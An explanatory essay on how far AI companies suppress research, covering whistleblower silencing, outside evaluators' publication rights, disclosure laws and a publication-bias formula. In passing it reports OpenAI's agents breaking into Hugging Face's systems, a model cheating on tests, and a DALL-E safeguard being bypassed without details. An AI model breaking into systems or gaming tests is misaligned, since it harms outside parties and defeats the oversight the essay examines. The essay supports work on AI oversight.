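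A study also doesn't become more accurate because a company tried to hide it. Nobody outside the company may have checked a leaked document, yet readers tend to trust it more than a published one because nobody polished it for the public. "Stronger Baselines" deserved more trust after the San Diego team tested its main claim on circuits that anyone could download, and after other researchers replicated the team's annealing results. Project Mercury has had no comparable public test, so its result should count for less, however damaging the internal messages about it may sound.

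## Allowing for employees who cannot speak freely

Lawsuits made the chip-design draft and Project Mercury public. Most other reports exist because an employee decided to talk, and many employees cannot do that safely. The number of reports about a company therefore depends both on how often it withholds research and on how freely its staff can speak. Suppose one company blocks 20 papers and its staff reveal one in 20, while another blocks four and its staff reveal half. Readers will hear of one blocked paper at the first company and two at the second, although the first blocked five times as many.

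Changes in the number of cases over time can also reflect changes in reporting rather than in company behavior. The AI Whistleblower Initiative found 16 anonymous cases in about a year, up to February 2026, while its six named cases unfolded over many years. Companies may have behaved worse, but more reporters were also covering AI, and staff may have learned to talk anonymously. OpenAI accounts for six of the 16 cases and Elon Musk's company xAI for five, which could reflect where reporters have good sources. The group also chose its 22 cases from more than 70 it reviewed, so its totals depend on which ones it chose.

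### What keeps people silent

Employees may have signed both a non-disclosure agreement, which normally covers unpublished results, and a non-disparagement agreement. If a company cancels only the non-disparagement agreement, a former employee is free to call the company reckless but is still barred from describing a paper it blocked. This may be why the named critics of OpenAI's economic research were vaguer than the anonymous ones.

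Employees also have a financial reason not to speak freely. AI companies often give them much of their pay as equity, meaning a share in the company. If the company is private, employees can usually sell their equity only when the company arranges a sale, so it can punish a critic by excluding them.

Current staff can also lose their jobs, and anonymity gives them limited protection. Perhaps only the authors, a manager and a few reviewers know that a company blocked a particular paper, so if a newspaper reports it, the company has a short list of suspects. In one of the anonymous cases that the AI Whistleblower Initiative lists, OpenAI's security team reportedly gave a special version of ChatGPT access to internal Slack messages, email and documents, then used it to work out which employees had seen the leaked information that appeared in news stories.

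The more people who know about something, the more an outsider can infer from their silence. Suppose each person who knows about a blocked paper has a 2% chance of ever telling a reporter, and each decides independently. If five people know, the chance that nobody talks is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. If 200 people know, it falls to about 2%. Under these assumptions, silence would be good evidence that a company-wide practice did not exist, but almost no evidence that a single paper was not blocked.

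But employees don't decide independently whether to speak. A dismissal can frighten a whole team, and the same contract terms can bind everyone who leaves. These pressures can keep even a large group quiet, as when hundreds of people knew about OpenAI's exit agreements before the public learned of them.

### OpenAI's exit agreements, May 2024

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that she had seen the agreement OpenAI gave to departing employees. It barred them from ever criticizing the company and from acknowledging that the agreement existed, according to the passage Willison (2024) quotes. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, meaning equity they had already earned.

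Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement when he left. The AI Whistleblower Initiative estimates that he risked losing equity worth about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth at the time.

Sam Altman apologized the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision, according to *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, a blog post that quotes both Vox and Altman. Vox then published company documents that made it harder to believe that he had not known. Altman had signed papers that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity, and Jason Kwon had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign within 60 days or lose their equity. Altman may have been telling the truth, since executives do sign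 long documents without reading every clause. OpenAI's claim that it never took anyone's equity may also be true, but the threat could have kept former employees quiet without being carried out.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to tell former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It also removed the non-disparagement language from the standard papers and released former staff from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). A provision is mutual if the company has also promised not to criticize the employee.

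Outsiders could not easily check who was free to speak. Bloomberg reported that the release covered a majority of past employees, and *OpenAI Fallout*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that anyone still under the contract could not say so. The AI Whistleblower Initiative cites another LessWrong post for the claim that the agreements had bound more than 500 people, of whom only five had publicly confirmed their release. Most people who receive such a letter have no reason to announce it, so the low count does not show that the others were still bound.

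Kwon told staff that the equity provision dated from 2019. So for about five years, OpenAI had a practice that affected nearly everyone who left, and it became widely known only after one person refused to sign. Anyone who counted public complaints in April 2024 would have concluded that OpenAI's former employees had few grievances.

### What "A Right to Warn" alleges, June 2024

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 from OpenAI and 2 from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Seven gave their names. Six of those had already left OpenAI or DeepMind, and the seventh, Neel Nanda, still worked at DeepMind. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the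 letter.

The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or retaliate by interfering with equity and similar benefits.
2. They would provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
3. They would let current and former staff raise such concerns publicly, provided that staff protected trade secrets.
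4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The fourth demand went furthest, since it would sometimes excuse a breach of confidentiality. The signatories accepted that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, employees should use it first.

The letter's signatories wrote that AI companies know a great deal about their systems' dangers but have only weak obligations to share what they know with governments, and none to share it with the public. They said confidentiality agreements stopped employees from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be ignoring them. They also said ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focus on illegal acts, and many AI risks were not yet regulated. Some signatories feared retaliation. People sometimes cite the letter as proof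 that AI companies suppress research, which is a different allegation.

The letter supports a claim about silenced warnings and weak oversight, but it does not identify a paper that a company blocked, delayed or reworded. That omission is not evidence that there were no such papers, because describing one could have broken the agreements the signatories objected to.

### The complaint to the SEC, July 2024

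The next complaint was about whether employees could talk to the government. One or more anonymous whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces investor-protection law, to investigate OpenAI's contracts. They submitted the complaint in June, according to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*, and a follow-up letter dated 1 July became public on 13 July.

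*Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), by the whistleblowers' law firm, KKC, summarizes their allegations. They alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Employees allegedly also had to keep the agreements secret and waive the rewards that Congress offers to whistleblowers. The lawyers wanted the SEC to inspect every such contract, fine OpenAI for each improper one, and make it inform past and current staff of their rights.

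"Illegal" was the lawyers' conclusion, not a regulator's finding. The Washington Post could not determine whether the SEC had opened an investigation. Much of the complaint concerned contracts that OpenAI had begun to change in May, though the lawyers argued that the company should still answer for the old ones.

Senator Chuck Grassley then wrote to Altman to ask how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and how often OpenAI had agreed (Grassley, 2024). The answers would help readers judge how much goes unreported, because they would count refused requests as well as approved ones. Readers could learn little from them about blocked papers, though, because permission to talk to the SEC does not include permission to publish a study.

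### A deleted letter at Microsoft

A company can also silence a current employee without a special contract. In early December 2023, Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, found a way around some of the safeguards in DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator. Microsoft, which uses the model in Copilot Designer, told him to report the flaw to OpenAI, and he did. On 14 December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3.

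In *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, a letter to Microsoft's board with earlier letters attached, Jones (2024) writes that his manager then told him the legal department wanted him to delete the post at once and would email its reasons later. He says he deleted it and asked repeatedly for the reasons over the following month, but in March the legal department was still refusing to communicate with him directly.

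Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and had recommended that Jones use its internal reporting channels (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). This response does not explain the deletion, and Jones says he did use internal channels. One of his posts on an internal forum received more than 70,000 views, and a senior manager told him that reports to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI were not reaching the Copilot Designer team.

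The flaw was still open when Jones published his letter, so the company may have had a good reason to act quickly. But he had described the kind of images the flaw allowed without explaining how to produce them, so an attacker would have learned little. Many employers would also object to an employee publicly telling a business partner to withdraw its product, even if the employee wrote, as Jones did, that the views were personal.

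Jones's account is detailed and first-hand, and he attached the deleted letter, but he knows of the lawyers' demand only through his manager. The case is good evidence of a silenced warning, but not of withheld research in the usual sense, because Jones had tested the product on his own initiative and was not trying to publish a company study.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI, October 2026

OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026. Two of them had helped investigate an incident that summer in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI had let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records about the incident.

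NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the three employees' differing accounts of what OpenAI told them. Balesni wrote that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He denied sharing its intellectual property. Korbak, the technical contact for the outside investigation, wrote that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Wang wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and had been unable to get it removed afterward. That explains why she could open the inbox, but NPR's account does not make clear whether she did so after she no longer needed to.

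OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the problems went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company also said it agreed with the recommendations, including continuing to work with outside researchers, in the open letter the three published on 8 October.

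These accounts are partly compatible. A researcher who told METR more than OpenAI had authorized would have both mishandled information and helped an outside check on the company. The dispute is over how much each researcher was authorized to share, and OpenAI has not published evidence that would let outsiders decide.

Whoever is right about the dismissals, their effect on the remaining staff matters to a reader trying to interpret silence. *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post, reports that the three wrote that their dismissal had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". They had an interest in saying this and were no longer inside the company to see it. But the claim is plausible, because employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong will tend to avoid anything similar. If fewer reports of withheld research come out of OpenAI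 in 2027, that alone will not show that the company is withholding less.

### DeepMind's lifetime clause

A month later the Washington Post reported that staff at Google DeepMind were protesting a non-disparagement clause in their contracts that still applies after they leave. Many had to sign it to get the job, as Wilkins notes, whereas OpenAI's staff were presented with theirs when they left. Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*.

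Google responded that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and did not plan to enforce the clause against people who had left. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* (5 November) reports that Google had begun leaving the clause out of new contracts but had not changed the existing ones. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) likewise reports easier terms only for new hires.

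Leaving the old contracts alone limits the value of this change. The employees who know most about past decisions joined years ago, and they still have the clause. Google's assurance helps them somewhat, but a company can change its plans, and few employees would risk their savings on a spokesperson's statement. One anonymous employee argued that if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose must be to intimidate. Lawyers may instead have copied it from an old template without anyone reviewing it, although that explanation becomes weaker the longer Google keeps the clause after the protest.

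The clause has not silenced everyone. Nanda signed the 2024 letter under his own name while working at DeepMind, and Nicholas Carlini publicly criticized its publication rules when he left in 2025, though it is not known whether either man's contract contained the clause. The staff who spoke to the Post in 2026 wanted to warn the public about AI's harms, but they did not describe a particular study that Google had stopped. Doing so could have broken their separate duty of confidentiality, which would remain even if Google deleted the clause.

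### Resignations that belong in another category

People often cite two well-known resignations from autumn 2026 alongside these cases. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, explained his departure in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. According to The News International, he argued that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and should have overlapping safeguards like those of nuclear power plants and busy airports. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with dire warnings about where the technology was heading. NPR reports that the Hugging Face incident contributed to his decision.

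Robinson alleged carelessness and Coxon alleged danger, but neither is reported to have said that a company blocked or softened a study. It is therefore a mistake to count them as examples of suppressed research. Tom Cunningham and Miles Brundage, by contrast, complained partly about research and publishing when they left OpenAI.

Robinson wrote a dozen safety reports, so he would have been in an excellent position to notice if executives had removed bad results from them. He reportedly criticized OpenAI for rushing, not for falsifying or hiding findings. This is only slight evidence in favor of those reports, because he may still owe OpenAI confidentiality about how it edited them.

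### What the law now protects

Whistleblower laws could make silence less common, but each of them covers only certain people and subjects.

| Law | What employees may report | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Protects staff whose job involves serious safety risks; covers reports to officials or inside the company, not to newspapers |
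| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025 | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, and failures to deal with substantial and specific dangers from AI | Only a proposal; concerns reports to the government or inside the company |
| European Union (EU) whistleblower rules, which the AI Act extends to breaches of that act | Breaches of the AI Act and of other listed EU laws | Going public is protected only in limited circumstances |
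| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health or safety, environmental damage, and cover-ups of these | Strict conditions for going to the press |

Some of the doubt about DeepMind's clause comes from British law. A contract term is void in the UK to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, and disclosing a danger to health or safety can qualify even if nobody has broken a law. A London researcher with evidence that a model endangers people therefore has more protection than the contract suggests, and much more than one who only thinks that Google's leaders are unwise.

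SB 53 also requires the largest developers to give covered staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally, and to update each person who reports monthly on what the company has done. This resembles the second demand in the 2024 letter. The AI Whistleblower Initiative says that Kokotajlo's case influenced both SB 53 and the federal bill, but elsewhere on the same page it says the direct link is unknown.

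OpenAI recently updated its policy for handling whistleblower complaints, following similar steps by Anthropic, according to The Information. The same article reports that both companies, among others, had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. When the AI Whistleblower Initiative asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one company, which the article does not name, sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

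These laws do little for a researcher whose paper would merely embarrass the company. If OpenAI dropped a study of men's and women's use of ChatGPT, as the anonymous sources allege, the economists involved would have had no catastrophe, crime or safety hazard to report. The new laws may therefore lead to more reports about dangerous models while reports about withheld social and economic research stay rare, even if companies withhold both kinds of information equally often.

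### Reasons to doubt the people who speak

A reader can allow for silent employees and still doubt some of those who talk. Someone who has just lost a job or an argument with a manager may be angry, and may remember an ordinary editorial decision as censorship. Employees can also benefit from speaking out. Three of the AI Whistleblower Initiative's six named insiders went on to found organizations that work on AI accountability, and the SEC pays whistleblowers a share of large penalties. Whistleblowers' lawyers benefit from publicity as well.

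The harms of speaking out often outweigh these benefits. One of the six, Lukasz Krupski, raised safety concerns at Tesla, won two legal cases and received about £10,000, but remains unemployed. A person who gives up a lot to speak is probably sincere but may still be wrong. Kokotajlo's willingness to risk $2 million does not improve the accuracy of anyone's account of a paper they never read.

An honest witness may also see only part of a decision. Jones wrote that he still did not know whether Microsoft had passed his letter to OpenAI's board or had just wanted to avoid bad publicity. A scientist whose paper stalls in review may know that a lawyer objected, but not why. It helps to separate what such a witness saw from the motive they infer, because an email ordering a deletion can be solid evidence even when the motive is a guess.

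Not all AI researchers are afraid. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes scientists who openly criticize their employers' strategies on social media. These scientists are so sought after that some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies backed a public petition to slow the development of the most advanced systems, and several of Coxon's colleagues endorsed Coxon's concerns while still working at Anthropic.

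Silence therefore means more from some people than from others. If a famous scientist with several job offers publishes regularly and never complains about review, that is modest evidence that the company treats their papers fairly. It is much weaker evidence of how the company treats the papers of a junior economist whose equity has not vested and whose unpublished results only four colleagues have seen.

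## Checking whether outside evaluators could publish freely

When employees cannot speak, an outside evaluator may be able to publish some of what they know. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found a miscounted survey answer in one of Anthropic's safety reports and publicly reported the mistake. But an outside report corrects for what a company withholds only if the company does not control the report. Evaluators usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement to get access.

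Before relying on such a report, a reader should find out who chose the evaluator and who paid, since a developer that picks its own evaluator can pick a lenient one or stop inviting a strict one. The reader should also check what the evaluator could see. A team that has only the finished model can't tell whether the company's staff got alarming results from a test a month earlier. It also matters who could edit or veto the text. A right to remove secrets is narrower than a right to stop publication, but a company can use either to suppress an unfavorable result. If the evaluator marks the cuts, readers at least know where something is missing. Readers can't tell how freely an evaluator could publish unless it discloses these terms.

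### The dispute over publication rights

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources were two people familiar with the talks who declined to be named.

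The companies feared that embedded evaluators, outside staff who work inside a company with access to its internal records, could take secrets to competitors. One source told Reuters that the proposed precautions included having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Barring simultaneous work would protect secrets without affecting what an evaluator writes, but having employees watch is riskier because a researcher may be less frank with an evaluator while a colleague is listening.

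Both companies still wanted strict control as of 5 October, according to Stan's summary of the Reuters story. By 8 October, one source said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms until those firms were familiar with its models. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It said it usually removed confidential details and let evaluators disclose any large cuts. In these replies, the companies disputed how much control they had wanted, but neither denied wanting some.

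Reuters also saw a contract that, according to Stan's summary, states that the AI companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. That would be very generous, and it doesn't match the terms METR has disclosed, under which OpenAI and Anthropic could remove any non-public information. The contract may cover other evaluators, or only certain details. Until someone publishes it, the terms printed in each report are a better guide to what evaluators could publish.

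### When evidence of risk is also a trade secret

A person who knew about earlier dealings with the companies told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies consider crucial intellectual property. Suppose a company's AI systems do so much of its research that better models arrive twice as fast. Regulators would want to know because safety staff would have half as long to test each model, and competitors would want to know too, especially how the company did it. A company reporting a software flaw can publish the conclusion and withhold the method, but that may not be enough here because the conclusion itself may be useful to a competitor.

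The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

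Anthropic's public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. The word "roughly" seems unlikely to have helped a competitor, so trade secrecy is a poor excuse for the vaguer wording. The difference also mattered to the assessment of risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

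Similar disputes arise over a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. This reasoning is often the best evidence of why an AI agent misbehaved, but competitors can use it to train their own models.

### What OpenAI could review

METR (2026) began its June report on the model GPT-5.6 Sol with a note that OpenAI's "comms and legal team required review and approval of this post". METR explained in a footnote that the two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and would not approve conclusions about safety. METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

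METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 also had a note on independence. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what METR had removed from the report: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI. He wrote that none of these removals affected the report's conclusions or tone.

OpenAI does not seem to have used its approval of the Sol report to protect its image. METR reported that it had caught Sol cheating on tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same setup, and an executive who wanted to remove bad news would have cut that finding first. But the understanding was informal, so either side could end it, and nobody knows what OpenAI would have done about a finding that could have stopped a launch.

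METR and Redwood Research had much deeper access that summer, when they investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, interviewed nine researchers in some depth, and studied about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chains of thought. For the first two visits, OpenAI gave them only about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they described the gaps in this sample, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler search, including some they already had.

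OpenAI also set important limits:

- It defined the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. Earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems were outside it.
- The investigators could not assess the company's safeguards, its own inquiry or its plans to fix the problem.
- They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident.
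- OpenAI could remove any non-public information. It limited verbatim quotations from the chains of thought to 30, although the private report had more than 100, and it even had the investigators cut part of a name that one agent had given itself.

METR marked these cuts and paraphrases, and disclosed that it had edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, which it had not done with the Sol report. In another footnote, METR admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced its judgment while drafting and editing, though it stood by its conclusions. The admission is unusually candid, and it shows how a company can soften a report without asking for anything. That autumn, OpenAI dismissed several staff, including its technical contact for the inquiry, for reasons that the two sides dispute.

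### Anthropic's reviews

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how little the number of cuts reveals about an evaluator's freedom.

Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five of them initially gave answers other than the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted those five again and then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also noted that "less than 50%" could mean anything from 0% to almost 50%. It agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly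 because of evidence from outside the report, such as its own tests.

Anthropic could have vetoed this review but didn't, and it removed nothing from it. Because Anthropic planned to correct the survey result, METR wrote an updated review without the criticism of that result. METR (2026) published both versions and recommended the original, so readers can see what Anthropic got wrong before the correction.

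Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under similar terms. Anthropic could veto or redact their review, but it redacted nothing and they changed no conclusions. They published this on 20 October, a week after Anthropic had told Reuters that evaluators it already knew decided what to publish. Anthropic's reply accurately described how it had behaved, but not the rights it held.

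By then Anthropic had announced new terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, so that the team could share evidence and conclusions that Anthropic could not publish in full. The first large result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November. The evaluators wrote that they could freely share their highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic described these cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

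Anthropic cut nothing when it held a veto but cut a great deal once METR had better access. The October review was based only on a report Anthropic had written, while the November team had seen extensive internal data, so the company had far more to remove in November and had probably not become more secretive. A review can have no redactions because the evaluator had little access.

The November assessment is best treated as expert testimony. Its conclusions are METR's own, but outsiders can't check how METR reached them, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Amodei's September promise was about key findings, so a company can keep it and still withhold nearly everything a skeptic would need to test those findings.

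### Who chooses and who pays

METR is funded by donations and, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, accepts no payment for these assessments. But companies give it free use of their models. In the Hugging Face inquiry, this amounted to about $400,000 in computing credits, which the investigators spent analyzing OpenAI's data.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. METR's criticism of the staff survey suggests that these ties have not kept it quiet. Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can take away any authority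 METR has over it, is harder to answer.

Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from the inside. Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Companies pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors work to legal standards, which don't yet exist for AI evaluators. OpenAI promised in September to let outside groups test its models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*).

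A government evaluator does not depend on payment from the company whose models it tests. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The institute reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. It also disclosed that a setup error had given the models extra access at the start, which made the result less impressive. The finding supports the "Critical" cyber risk rating that OpenAI had given both models, so it does not show whether the institute could publish something that OpenAI disputed.

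The institute still needs companies to give it their models. *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* (Linford, 2026) reports that until October the US government had been asking American companies to withhold new models from the institute. Governments can also be secretive. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that US officials refused to release key documents about their own voluntary testing program, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued to get them.

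| Report | Who paid the evaluator | What it could see | Company's power over the text | Cuts marked? | Terms disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (METR, 2025) | No company | The model's reasoning; OpenAI's assurances | Review before release | METR listed them later | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026) | No company | The model, its reasoning, some incidents | Approval; could block conclusions based on non-public information | No important changes, according to METR | Yes |
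| Hugging Face inquiry (METR and Redwood, 2026) | No company; free credits | About 1,300 transcripts from a set period | Could redact non-public information | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's February report (METR, 2026) | No company | The report and some internal material | Veto and redaction | No cuts | Yes |
| Anthropic's August report, misalignment section (METR, 2026) | No company | Anthropic's internal version | Veto and redaction | No cuts | Yes |
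| Research speed at Anthropic (METR, 2026) | No company | Extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information | Yes, with a table | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra (UK institute, 2026) | British government | The models with safeguards off | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Each time METR worked with a company, the company had chosen METR or agreed to work with it. METR's terms look worse than the British institute's partly because METR published them, and readers should not penalize an evaluator for disclosing its terms.

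### What companies must disclose

California's SB 53 now requires some disclosure regardless of what an evaluator can negotiate. The report it requires with each new frontier model must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.

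The ban could apply to a company that suppressed a study. For example, if staff found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon and the company then published a reassuring summary, the summary might be illegal. But someone would first have to find out about the study, so the ban works best when an employee is willing to report it and whistleblower law protects that employee.

| Rule or promise | What companies must do | Would a suppressed study come out? |
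|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish risk summaries; report serious safety incidents to the state; make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Perhaps, if it concerned catastrophic risk and someone revealed it |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Publish safety plans; report serious incidents within 72 hours; face fines for false statements | Only in similar cases, since much of the act follows SB 53 |
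| European Union code of practice | Send safety reports to the AI Office; generally use outside evaluators for the riskiest models | Regulators might see it if they asked for the right documents; the public might not |
| Promise to the White House | Hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | Only if auditors could see internal studies and publish what they found |

Most of the research in the earlier allegations would fall outside these rules. OpenAI's five economic and environmental projects, Meta's pilot on people who quit Facebook and the rebuttal of Google's chip-design paper had nothing to do with catastrophes. A duty to report safety incidents also doesn't cover a survey that a manager cancelled, because no incident occurred. None of the four rules requires a company to publish a list of its internal studies.

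The promise to the White House is the hardest to judge. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to a deadline for hiring external auditors. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so they will be hiring auditors before those standards exist. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and was one of the Hugging Face investigators, described a deeper problem in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026). She argues that companies do not yet make standardized safety claims that an auditor could verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

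An auditor could still check simpler things, such as whether a published summary left out a test the company had run. That would be the most direct way to find withheld safety research. But an auditor hired to examine safety controls would have little reason to ask about a dropped study of jobs.

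## Calculating how much to discount published results

No auditor can yet say how many internal studies an AI company has withheld, so anyone who relies on the published ones has to estimate what is missing. A short formula states that estimate more precisely than a general call for "caution", and anyone who disagrees can redo the calculation with other numbers.

### From finished studies to published ones

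Suppose a company finishes 400 studies of a product, and 100 of them have unfavorable results. It publishes 30 of those 100, and 270 of the 300 favorable ones. Readers see 30 unfavorable papers out of 300, so they will think 10% of the company's results were unfavorable, when the true share was 25%.

The calculation uses four quantities:

- **p** is the true share of unfavorable results among all finished studies (25% here).
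- **a** is the chance that an unfavorable result comes out as it is (0.3).
- **s** is the chance that an unfavorable result comes out looking favorable (zero here).
- **b** is the chance that a favorable result comes out (0.9).

As fractions of all finished studies, the unfavorable results that come out as they are amount to p × a, or pa. Those that come out looking favorable amount to ps, and the favorable results that come out amount to (1 − p)b. Readers see all three groups but recognize only the first as unfavorable. The unfavorable share of what they see, q, is therefore

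q = pa / (pa + ps + (1 − p)b)

Readers can count q and want to know p. Multiplying both sides by the denominator, collecting the terms that contain p and dividing gives

p = qb / (a(1 − q) + q(b − s))

When s is zero, it is easier to divide the number of published papers of each kind by the chance that a paper of that kind is published. In the example, this recovers the 100 unfavorable studies (30 / 0.3) and the 300 favorable ones (270 / 0.9).

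In that case only the ratio of b to a matters. A company that publishes 30% of its favorable results and 10% of its unfavorable ones distorts the record exactly as much as one that publishes 90% and 30%. If a six-month embargo like DeepMind's held back favorable and unfavorable results equally, it would reduce how much research readers see without making the results look more favorable.

### How much the guesses matter

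Here is what a reader should conclude after finding that 10% of a company's published results are unfavorable, under several guesses about the filter.

| a (unfavorable, published as it is) | s (unfavorable, published as if favorable) | b (favorable, published) | True share of unfavorable results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 26% |
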